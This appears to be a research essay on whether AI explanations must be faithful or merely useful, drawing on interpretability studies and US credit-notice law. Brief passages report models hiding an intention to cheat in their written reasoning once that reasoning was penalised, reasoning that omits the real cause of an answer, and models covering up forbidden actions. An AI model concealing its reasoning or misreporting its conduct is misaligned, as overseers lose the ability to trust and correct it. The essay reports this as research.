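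This matters less for many everyday explanations because they make no claim about steps. "The employee has been here only a short time" is most naturally read as a claim that the prediction depended on that fact, and comparing the model's answers for similar employees directly tests this. By Buijsman's standard, an explanation succeeds if it leads people to the right rule for nearby inputs. But when a model writes that it "first compared the symptoms and then ruled out an infection", a high gain is evidence that the answers are linked to the symptoms but doesn't test the order of the steps.

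The gain is also an average over thousands of cases. It gives Dana some reason to take the model's account of her refusal seriously, but she can't tell from it whether that account is one of the misleading ones. The score also depends on the predictors' abilities, since a more capable observer would have guessed some of what the explanations said. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points when they received explanations, and the other three by about 11 or 12.

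### Training a model to report what changes its output

If models don't reliably describe their own computation, developers can try to teach them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interventions to find the correct explanations to train on. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question ending with a line such as "Hint: A". They then removed the hint, ran the model again and recorded whether its answer changed and what it became. They trained a copy of the model to predict both results from the question with the hint.

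The trained copy was exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a Llama model with the same training. Before training, Qwen was right only 8.9 per cent of the time. The researchers arranged for the hint to make a difference in about half the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of them. Someone who relied on its account would have concluded that it hardly ever used hints.

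In a second task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from another sentence, as in activation patching, and the trained copy had to predict how the output would change. Its predictions were exactly right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for the Llama model.

These results are the best evidence that a model can learn to give faithful accounts of itself, because the researchers scored each account against the result of an intervention. But the accounts are narrow, each answering a fixed question about one change. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the model to do the explaining and left the original unchanged, so this is not self-explanation in the strict sense.

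In a third task, the explainers had to describe what kinds of text activate a given internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, did about as well as a copy of the model itself. A much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters did worse unless the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' internal states. Having similar internal states helped, which fits the objection to Binder and colleagues. This would help a bank, which could train a separate explainer, check it against reruns and leave its lending model unchanged. However, Li, Guo and colleagues say that people should always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

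### Texts said to describe internal states

Other methods take a model's activations while it reads a text, insert them into a second language model, and ask the second model what they contain. This second model, called a verbalizer, is often a copy of the first. Because it has direct access to the first model's internal states, its descriptions should, by Sarkar's reasoning, be far better grounded than a chatbot's account of itself.

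Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether access to a model's activations makes a difference. Earlier researchers had tested verbalizers on questions such as which currency a country uses. The first model reads text about the United States, the verbalizer receives its activations, and the right answer is "dollar". But anyone who has read the text can give that answer. Li and colleagues therefore gave only the text to an ordinary copy of the model. With Llama 3, the copy got 64 per cent right on average across six kinds of question, while the two verbalization methods got 64 and 38 per cent. With Ministral, the copy beat both methods.

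The researchers then trained the first model on invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist. The verbalizers had not been trained on these people, so they could answer correctly only by reading the information from the first model's activations. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. This may be partly because the activations they read didn't contain the invented facts, even though the model had learned them.

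A test in the opposite direction doesn't have this weakness. The experimenters trained the verbalizer, but not the model it was describing, on the invented facts. A faithful verbalizer should again have scored zero, because the other model had not learned those facts. Instead, the two methods gave the invented country correctly in 24 and 12 per cent of cases, attributing to the other model facts that only the verbalizer had learned.

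The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly simple questions, so they don't show that every such method fails. The language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, are trained to produce text that carries enough information to rebuild the activations. But the results show that access to internal states is not enough to ensure a grounded description. The scoring program's rerun gave good evidence about Dana's refusal without any record of the earlier run, while these verbalizers had such records and described something else. Researchers have to test each kind of claim separately to see whether the description is grounded.

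### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer can depend on that reasoning. Sarkar's account, in which a later run explains an earlier output, doesn't fit this case. The written reasoning may be part of the mechanism, but it can still leave out what determined the answer.

In an early demonstration, recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was the first option. Models then tended to choose the first option for new questions too, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice. In later tests, models that used a hint in the prompt mentioned it in their reasoning only a minority of the time. Mayne and colleagues point out that such cues influence newer models less often, so these tests reveal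 less about them. A model that ignores a planted hint may still fail to mention other things that affected its answer.

The reasoning is also not always more informative than an explanation written for the user. For the Qwen 3 models, predictors gained more from the explanations (135 words on average) than from the reasoning (722 words). This may be because the reasoning mixed the relevant facts with much else, while writing an explanation required singling them out.

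Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour to match. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often continued to cheat, so counting only open admissions would have overestimated how much it had improved. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

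## Usefulness as the standard for explanations

A developer who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating needs that reasoning to be true. But most people who receive explanations have no special interest in the model. A doctor wants to treat a patient well, and a loan officer wants to lend to people who will repay. Many researchers now argue that we should judge explanations by how much they help with such tasks.

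An explanation can be accurate without being useful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, give the example of a counterfactual that describes a model correctly but tells someone to change their age or race. They also found that researchers rarely check whether explanations help. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the researchers agreed with the model on only 88 per cent of the 25 answers they checked. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

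They then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1 per cent didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Even so, about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. If people can be wrong about whether an explanation helped them, researchers have to measure whether it did instead of relying on what people report.

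Testing faithfulness also depends on the reader's purpose. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked "dull" and "refund" in opposite orders, so we have to know what the reader wants the explanation for before we can choose a test. It seems simpler to check directly whether the explanation served that purpose.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues do this with decision theory. A decision problem in their framework has a set of *states*, which are the facts the decision-maker doesn't know, and a set of *actions* to choose from. A *utility function* scores each action in each state, and a probability distribution links the states to what the decision-maker can observe.

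In the loan example, the states are "would repay" and "would default", and the actions are lending and refusing. As before, a repaid loan earns the bank 10, a default costs it 90, and a refusal earns 0. Suppose there are 100 applicants, and someone who made perfect use of their forms could sort them into two groups of 50. In the safer group, 4 per cent would default, so the average loan earns 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = 6. In the riskier group, 36 per cent would default, so the average loan loses 26.

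The framework compares real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant probabilities, updates on the evidence without error and always picks the best action. If this reasoner observes a signal V, which might be a form, a prediction or an explanation, the expected score is

R(V) = E[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | V)]

where u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s. An ideal reasoner who couldn't tell the applicants apart would refuse them all, because lending to everyone would lose 1,000. Now add a loan officer who sees each form and the model's prediction, first without explanations and then with them.

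| Decision-maker | Loans to the safer group | Loans to the riskier group | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without the forms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer without explanations | 40 | 5 | 110 |
| Officer with explanations | 45 | 5 | 140 |
| Ideal reasoner with the forms | 50 | 0 | 300 |

The *theoretic value of explanation* is the difference between the ideal reasoner's scores with and without the forms, which is 300 here. It is the most that anyone could gain by treating applicants individually. The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that the officer's own decisions don't capture. An ideal reasoner who knew only those decisions would follow them and score 110, so the human-complementary value is 190. The *behavioural value* is what the explanations add to the officer's score, which is 30.

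An experiment alone would have given only the 30. The other figures show that the officer had much room to improve and that the explanations produced about a sixth of the possible gain. Had the human-complementary value been 5, even an excellent explanation could hardly have helped. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman and her colleagues therefore recommend checking both limits before running an experiment on people. If nobody agrees on the utilities, as with the bank and the public lender, they suggest taking the lowest theoretic value across a range of scoring rules.

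The theoretic value depends only on the task and is the same for every explanation, so its name is misleading. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes researchers choose tasks on which explanations could matter. To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how much an ideal reasoner would learn about the state from each explanation alone. In one demonstration with chest X-rays, a similar patient's case was more informative by this measure than LIME or SHAP.

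But an encoding explanation can also get a perfect score on this measure, as would the selector that kept the top-left pixel for every cat and the bottom-right pixel for every dog, because the ideal reasoner knows which position goes with which animal. The score measures how much the explanation reveals about the animal, regardless of how.

The results also depend on whether the utility function includes everything that matters. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly predicts a student will regret studying physics. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. That would lower her score if the utility function counts only regret, though she might prefer to choose knowing the reason. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified.

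### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. If X is the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The idea is that someone with an itemised receipt learns nothing from the total at the bottom, provided they can add. Similarly, an ideal reasoner who has Dana's form and the model's output can work out the explanation without anyone supplying it. In terms of probabilities,

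p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ) × p(z | x, ŷ, s) / p(z | x, ŷ)

The form x and the prediction ŷ determine the explanation z, so both probabilities of z are 1 and they cancel. The reasoner's beliefs about whether Dana would repay therefore stay the same, and so does the best action. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for a reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

This holds for faithful and unfaithful explanations alike. Explanations can still help people, because a loan officer, for example, can't extract everything a form implies. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can help someone with limited abilities. It may make information easier to use, or help the person judge whether the prediction is right.

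Suppose the officer knows about the new flats in Dana's postcode but doesn't think of them when the model returns "deny". An explanation that assigns 20 points to the postcode would remind him of them, and he could overrule the model. An ideal reasoner would already have taken the flats into account. The explanation helps the officer because it is faithful. A letter about Dana's four months in her job would not have reminded him of the flats.

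### When the decision is about the model

The proof also assumes that the model is fixed and that the uncertainty is about something else. Suppose instead that an engineer has to find out whether a computer is running a program that computes (a + b)·c or one that computes a·c + b·c. Given 2, 3 and 4, both return 20, so if the two programs were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after the engineer sees the input and output. A faithful explanation that the program first added a and b would show that it is the one that computes (a + b)·c.

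The input and output don't determine the explanation, so it is no longer redundant. Its probability is 1 if the first program is running and 0 if the second is, so the terms in the proof no longer cancel. An auditor who doesn't know the bank's scoring formula is in the engineer's position. The auditor can learn what the postcode contributed from a faithful attribution, but not from Dana's form and the word "deny."

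In one such task, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then picked one at random to continue each comment in a test set. A judge had to decide whether the chosen model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down a model's activity into many learned features, few of which are active at once. The judge saw the comment, the continuation and descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

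Because the model was chosen at random, the comment alone couldn't show which one had continued it, so any clue had to come from the continuation or the features. Three features contained nearly all the information that an ideal reasoner could use. The judge's accuracy didn't change with one or two features, but it rose by two percentage points with three and by four with five (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 5).

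Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge was missing much of the available information and suggest training as a remedy. But they simulated the human judge's decisions with Qwen3-14B, the same language model that had written the descriptions of the features. The experiment shows that such features can carry information about a model, but not how well human auditors would use them.

### Highlights chosen at random

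Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies with human participants. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants had an AI prediction to help them tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Some also saw highlights on the words that influenced the prediction; Guo and colleagues describe these highlights as LIME heatmaps. Others saw two similar reviews as examples, and another group saw highlights on randomly chosen words.

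| Explanation | Rise in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

All three explanations helped, and people had a lot to gain. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available to an ideal reasoner. (Since each review appears only once in the data, Guo and colleagues estimated that value by grouping similar reviews. Otherwise the ideal reasoner could simply have looked up every answer.)

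In the second study, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The study compared explanations by experts with three kinds of automatic highlighting. Accuracy changed by between −0.02 and 0.01, and the clearest effect was a loss of 0.02 on the beer reviews when people saw explanations for both possible answers. Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising because the explanations added almost no information about the right answer to what people's own judgments contained. They say their framework would have predicted the result, though they applied it after the result was known.

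The random heatmaps matter most for the link between usefulness and faithfulness. They have no connection with how the model reached its output, yet they produced 70 per cent of the improvement that the real ones did. Someone who tested only the real heatmaps would have found a gain of 0.10 and might have taken it as a sign that people had understood the model.

The confidence intervals for the two kinds of highlight overlap between 0.07 and 0.10, which doesn't prove that the two were equally good. The estimates differ by 0.03, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives an interval of −0.02 to 0.08 for that difference. The real highlights may therefore have added nothing beyond the random ones, or their extra benefit may have been larger than the entire benefit of the random ones. The experiment is too small to show how much people gained from the highlights being about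 the model.

Random highlights could have helped by making people trust the prediction more. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes another experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. If people adopted the AI's answer for a random fifth of the reviews and used their own judgment for the rest, they would be right 58.6 per cent of the time. If something persuaded them to adopt it for three-fifths, their accuracy would rise by about 7 points, to 65.8 per cent, without their understanding the reviews or the AI any better.

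The same persuasion would do harm if people were more accurate than the AI. In the same experimenters' test with pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. Taking three-fifths of their answers from the AI instead of one-fifth would then lower people's accuracy from 79.4 to 76.2 per cent. This account of the random heatmaps is only a guess, since highlights of any kind might also make people read more carefully. But if it is right, the heatmaps helped only because the model was better than its users.

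People's opinions of explanations are even further removed from the mechanism. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations using the cues they mentioned, such as whether a review gives details of a real experience. In a test, 166 participants found these explanations more understandable, trustworthy and persuasive than highlighted words. Naveed and colleagues argue that we should judge explanations by how people reason and what they expect. But people may approve of an explanation because it matches how they judge reviews themselves, whether or not the classifier responded to the same cues. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone got better at spotting fakes.

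### The evidence from 106 experiments

Guo and colleagues support their doubts about current explanations with a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, not 370 studies as Guo and colleagues write. The figure of 370 is the number of effect sizes, which are separate measurements of how much a combination of people and AI gained or lost.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average performance by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Neither result differed significantly between experiments that included an explanation and those that didn't, so Guo and colleagues report the main finding correctly despite the wrong count.

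Vaccaro and colleagues go further and say that explanations don't affect how well people and AI work together, but a lack of statistical significance can't establish that. They compared experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems, and those differences could have hidden a benefit from explanations. Chance explains very little of the variation between the effect sizes. They suspect, for example, that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

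The experiments also appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they can't settle how people use explanations from current language models. They suggest that simply adding an explanation has not reliably improved decisions. This counts somewhat against both standards. Researchers who pursued faithfulness didn't get usefulness as a by-product, and anyone who defines explanations by their usefulness would have to say that many familiar ones barely qualify.

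Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a clearer difference. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on the AI. If so, the same explanation may be very useful to a skilled radiologist and useless to a student, although it describes the model equally well in both cases.

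### Purposes that still require the truth

Several writers who emphasise usefulness don't accept every useful statement as an explanation. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) distinguishes what someone wants explained, who wants it explained, why they want it, and the method that produces the explanation. The right method depends on the purpose, so no method is best for everyone. Dana and the regulator, for example, needed different facts about the same refusal.

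This is a good reason to choose explanations by their purpose, and it is compatible with requiring them to be faithful. If Dana wants an explanation of the output "deny", a method that only produces career advice doesn't serve that purpose, however much the advice helps her.

Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly require faithfulness in most cases, because an explanation presented as reflecting a model must be consistent with it. But faithfulness isn't sufficient. A heatmap may correctly mark a lesion on a breast scan without helping the radiologist make a diagnosis or decide what to do next. An explanation also needs other properties, such as completeness or robustness, depending on the task.

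They allow an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The doctor who learned that nine of the last ten predictions of death had been right was such a user. But a record of past accuracy makes no claim about how the model produced its output, so it isn't an unfaithful explanation. The exception shows that some people who ask for an explanation would be better off with other information.

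Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, develop the idea of usefulness in more detail. They treat an explanation as an answer that a speaker chooses in order to help a listener, and they define how good an explanation is as

Goodness = expected reward with the explanation − expected reward without it

This is very close to the behavioural value, although Harding and colleagues calculate it from a model of conversation and Guo and colleagues measure it in experiments.

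In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them can cause fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch causes fires, only drought does, it takes both, or either is enough. The thatch contributed to this fire in three of the four, so he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it did.

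If someone tells Bob that the house burned because of its thatch, he can rule out the possibility that only drought causes fires, and the 75 per cent rises to 100. If they tell him it burned because of the drought, he can rule out the possibility that only thatch causes fires, and the 75 per cent falls to 67. If the fire really took both, then both answers are true, but the one about the thatch is better for Bob because it helps him decide about his roof. A farmer with a tiled roof and a dry field might prefer the one about the drought.

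A false answer isn't an explanation, however, even if it meets Bob's needs. Harding and colleagues build causation into the meaning of "because", so "the house burned because of its thatch" is true only if the thatch was an actual cause of the fire. In an old example they discuss, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. Hearing about the pills might make this less surprising to someone who doesn't know that men can't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain it. If Alice gives a reason for her suntan that has nothing to do with its causes, her answer may help in some other way, but "it would just not count as an explanation".

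The same rule applies to the bank's letter. Dana's four months in her job did not cause the model to return "deny", so the sentence "we refused you because you are new to your job" is false, even if it leads her to do something that later helps her. Harding and colleagues judge how good an explanation is entirely by its usefulness, but they still reject the letter because they rank only true statements by usefulness.

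They also propose a standard task for cases where nobody knows what the listener wants to do. The listener chooses something to change to try to alter the fact in question, and scores a point if the change works. An applicant who believed the letter would choose to change months in the job and would score nothing.

### Laboratories turn to practical work

Google DeepMind's shift towards practical interpretability follows similar reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want researchers to test their work on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. Researchers may explore out of curiosity, but the team advises them to limit the time they spend on it and to validate their findings on a proxy task. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only after these have failed.

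Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, worked better than complex methods. Someone can steer a model successfully without being able to explain any particular output.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach makes research on a model's internals compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources. The work that survives is whatever does well on the task, "not whatever produced understanding". Its example is the language autoencoder, which turns internal activity into text. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and the model that writes the description can invent thoughts the other model never had.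 A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton could hardly have foreseen what mechanics would change.

Both objections are about which research to fund, and a laboratory could reasonably answer them by funding some of each kind. They don't show that a proxy task is a bad test of a method presented as a solution to a practical problem. Success on the task may also support a claim about the mechanism, depending on the task. Steering a model towards politeness may not require a true account of its internal states, but finding out why it lied usually will.

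Anthropic's reasons for its shift towards practical work mostly involve tasks of the second sort. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who only read outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey's team also investigates cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For these purposes, an explanation has to be faithful to be useful, because an investigator who accepts a convincing but false answer will correct the wrong thing.

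### Placebos and good advice

The random heatmaps suggest the main objection to making usefulness the only standard. Suppose a review site shows one group of customers the words its classifier relied on, a second group random words, and a third group passages marked by a fraud investigator who knew nothing about the classifier. If all three groups become equally good at spotting fakes, the three sets of highlights are equally useful. But only the first set helps explain why the classifier called a review fake, because the random words are a placebo and the investigator's passages are a separate judgement of the review.

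Someone who favours usefulness can answer that good experiments include a placebo, so the site should count only the improvement beyond what random words achieve. This is sound advice and would have made many studies of explanations more informative. In the hotel experiment, it would reduce the credit for the real heatmaps from 0.10 to 0.03. But it doesn't rule out the investigator's passages, which could easily outperform both the random words and the classifier's own passages by supplying better evidence about the reviews, as a justification does. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count estimates of uncertainty as explanations, since the probability that a prediction is correct informs a decision directly. That probability can be extremely useful, but it doesn't explain why the model made the prediction.

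The site could also ask people which words they would have to change to make the classifier return "genuine", much as Mayne and colleagues had predictors guess a model's answers to altered cases. The investigator's passages would not help wherever the classifier had learned a pattern that no investigator would think of, such as counting a mention of a particular airport against a review. Random words would almost never help. On this task, usefulness does distinguish an explanation of the output from a placebo and from advice.

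It can do so because the right answers are now facts about the classifier. In Guo and colleagues' framework, the state unknown to the decision-maker is the model's behavior, and an explanation's score depends on whether it is right about that behavior. Even then, as with the two arithmetic programs, people could predict the effect of every change while holding false beliefs about the classifier's internal steps.

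## Uses that depend on the actual mechanism

Anyone whose next step depends on what a model did needs an explanation that is true of the model, such as a customer who wants to know which words to change in a review. United States law requires lenders to supply such explanations. When they refuse credit, they must send an adverse action notice in which they give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell her that she can ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements.

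*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason. It must do so even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan.

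The letter about Dana's four months in her job breaks both rules, because it names a factor with a weight of zero and omits her debts and her postcode. It breaks them whether or not its advice is good. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an unfaithful explanation with almost the same case, a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it.

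Many lenders tick reasons on a standard form. If the form lacks the real reason, ticking the closest one is not enough either, according to an appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would suggest that it had considered others.

Under the commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the reasons must come from the stage of the decision that led to the refusal. If an application passes the scoring model and a loan officer then refuses it after reading the file, the lender must give reasons from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. A lender also can't meet its duty by passing on the factors that lowered the applicant's credit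 score, because those explain the score, and the applicant is entitled to know why this lender refused her.

### Two purposes and a changing law

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes in the history of the notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, which works only if they can't substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notices were also meant to inform applicants, who may be able to improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records. If a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment, an applicant given a false reason will check the wrong entry.

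In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions by complex algorithms. The agency's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many others. The withdrawal did not change the Act, the rule or the commentary.

The CFPB made a larger change in April 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it deleted every reference in Regulation B to disparate impact, meaning discrimination through the effects of a policy. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and placed restrictions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July and did not change the notices or the ban on disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race.

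The law firm thought it unclear whether the courts would accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, and the courts may soon have to decide. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on 29 October. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second challenge to the rule.

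If the rule survives, accurate notices will probably matter more. Someone can show a discriminatory effect by comparing refusal rates between groups, without explaining any single refusal, but a claim of disparate treatment depends on the lender's actual grounds. Dana could once have argued from statistics about who lives in the listed postcodes, but under the new rule she would need evidence of why the bank listed them. If her notice gives postcode as a reason, she at least knows which factor to investigate.

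### How Wells Fargo researchers choose the reasons

A lender can easily name the factors behind an adverse decision if its model only adds points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the lender needs a method for working out how much each contributed. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

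Their model predicts the probability p that an applicant will default, and they work with its log-odds, f = ln(p / (1 − p)). They compare the refused applicant D with a reference applicant A whom the lender would approve, and divide the difference in f among the factors. With two factors, the share of the first is

E₁ = ½[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½[f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 from the reference's value to the applicant's while factor 2 has the applicant's value. The second bracket is the effect of the same switch while factor 2 has the reference's value. This is called *baseline Shapley*, a Shapley value in which an "unknown" factor takes the value it has for A. The lender reports the factors with the largest shares.

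Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, with a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25 per cent. They compared one applicant, whose predicted chance was 29.4 per cent, with a favourable profile built from the 75th percentile of each factor, whose chance was 1.6 per cent. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account made up 59.4 per cent of the difference, and recent inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, made up 36.2 per cent, so these would be the two reasons for the refusal.

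The inquiries were originally two separate factors, with shares of 31.2 and 5.7 per cent. The second share was surprisingly small, and Nair and colleagues suspected this was because the two counts were closely correlated. Switching one without the other also produces unlikely applicants, for whom the model may be unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore switched correlated factors as a group.

Grouping makes the shares more dependable but the reasons less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group about credit cards doesn't show whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. It also warns that shares which add up exactly prove that the arithmetic accounts for the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison was a good one.

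Nair and colleagues also argue that more overdue accounts should never lower the predicted risk, because no lender could reasonably explain to an applicant a model that broke this rule. They built the rule into their network, which did slightly better on new customers than an unrestricted one (0.797 against 0.787 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). A lender that wants its reasons to sound plausible can therefore change the model and still explain it truthfully.

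### Which choices the setting supports

Shanklin and colleagues used their faithfulness functional to identify the choices in this procedure, then asked which ones the purpose and rules of the notices justify. They focused on the reference applicant and on effects that two factors produce together.

They conclude that the reference should be close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her, and she needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. The commentary supports them, since one of its two sample methods compares an applicant with people who only just passed. (The other compares her with all applicants.)

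The favourable profile in the demonstration doesn't meet this standard. The 25 per cent threshold is −1.10 in log-odds, and the refused applicant was at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. But the shares divide up her distance of 3.24 from the favourable profile, nearly fifteen times that gap, so they mostly explain why she isn't an outstanding customer.

The procedure allows a closer reference point, and Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the lender would approve the application. They see two drawbacks. That point depends on a boundary estimated from limited data, and it differs between applicants, which makes the reasons harder to explain to many customers. They also suggest looking for the nearest approval by varying only the factors the applicant can change.

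Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Overdue payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley divides the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists overdue payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bureau had misreported the credit use, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

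Ranking factors by what each would change on its own doesn't always work either. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, as with "dull" and "boring" in the film review. Neither factor would then count as a reason, although together they account for the whole penalty.

### Three factors and a notice with two reasons

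The choice of reference matters even without joint effects. Suppose a model adds up three factors, and an applicant scores 0.25 above the threshold for refusal. Compared with a favourable profile, her short credit history adds 1.2 to her score, her missed payments 0.9 and her card balance 0.3. People who only just gain approval average 1.1, 1.0 and 0.05 on the same factors.

| Factor | Applicant | Barely approved applicants | Difference |
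|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Missed payments | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Card balance | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.15 | 0.25 |

If the bank compares her with the favourable profile and gives two reasons, it will name her credit history and her missed payments. But lowering only her card balance to that profile's level would reduce her score by 0.3 and reverse the refusal. If the bank instead compares her with the barely approved applicants, her card balance is the largest reason and her missed payments are not a reason.

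The notice with two reasons is faithful if it means that those factors contributed most to her distance from the favourable profile, but false if she takes it to mean that nothing else could have changed the outcome. A notice about the card balance is faithful if it means that a lower balance would have been enough to reverse the refusal, or that her balance is where she compares worst with people who just qualified. It is false if it means that the balance contributed most to her score. The balance is also not the only factor that could have changed the outcome, because matching the favourable profile on either of the other factors would have reversed the refusal too.

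Which notice is more useful depends on her situation. If she wants to apply again, she needs to know about the card balance, because she can pay off a card this month but can't make her first account any older. If one of the missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, only the notice with two reasons will lead her to the error. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons and says only that more than four are unlikely to help, so the bank could name all three factors here but would have to choose if there were twenty.

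Both notices are useful because of something true about the model, as a letter about her months in the job would not be.

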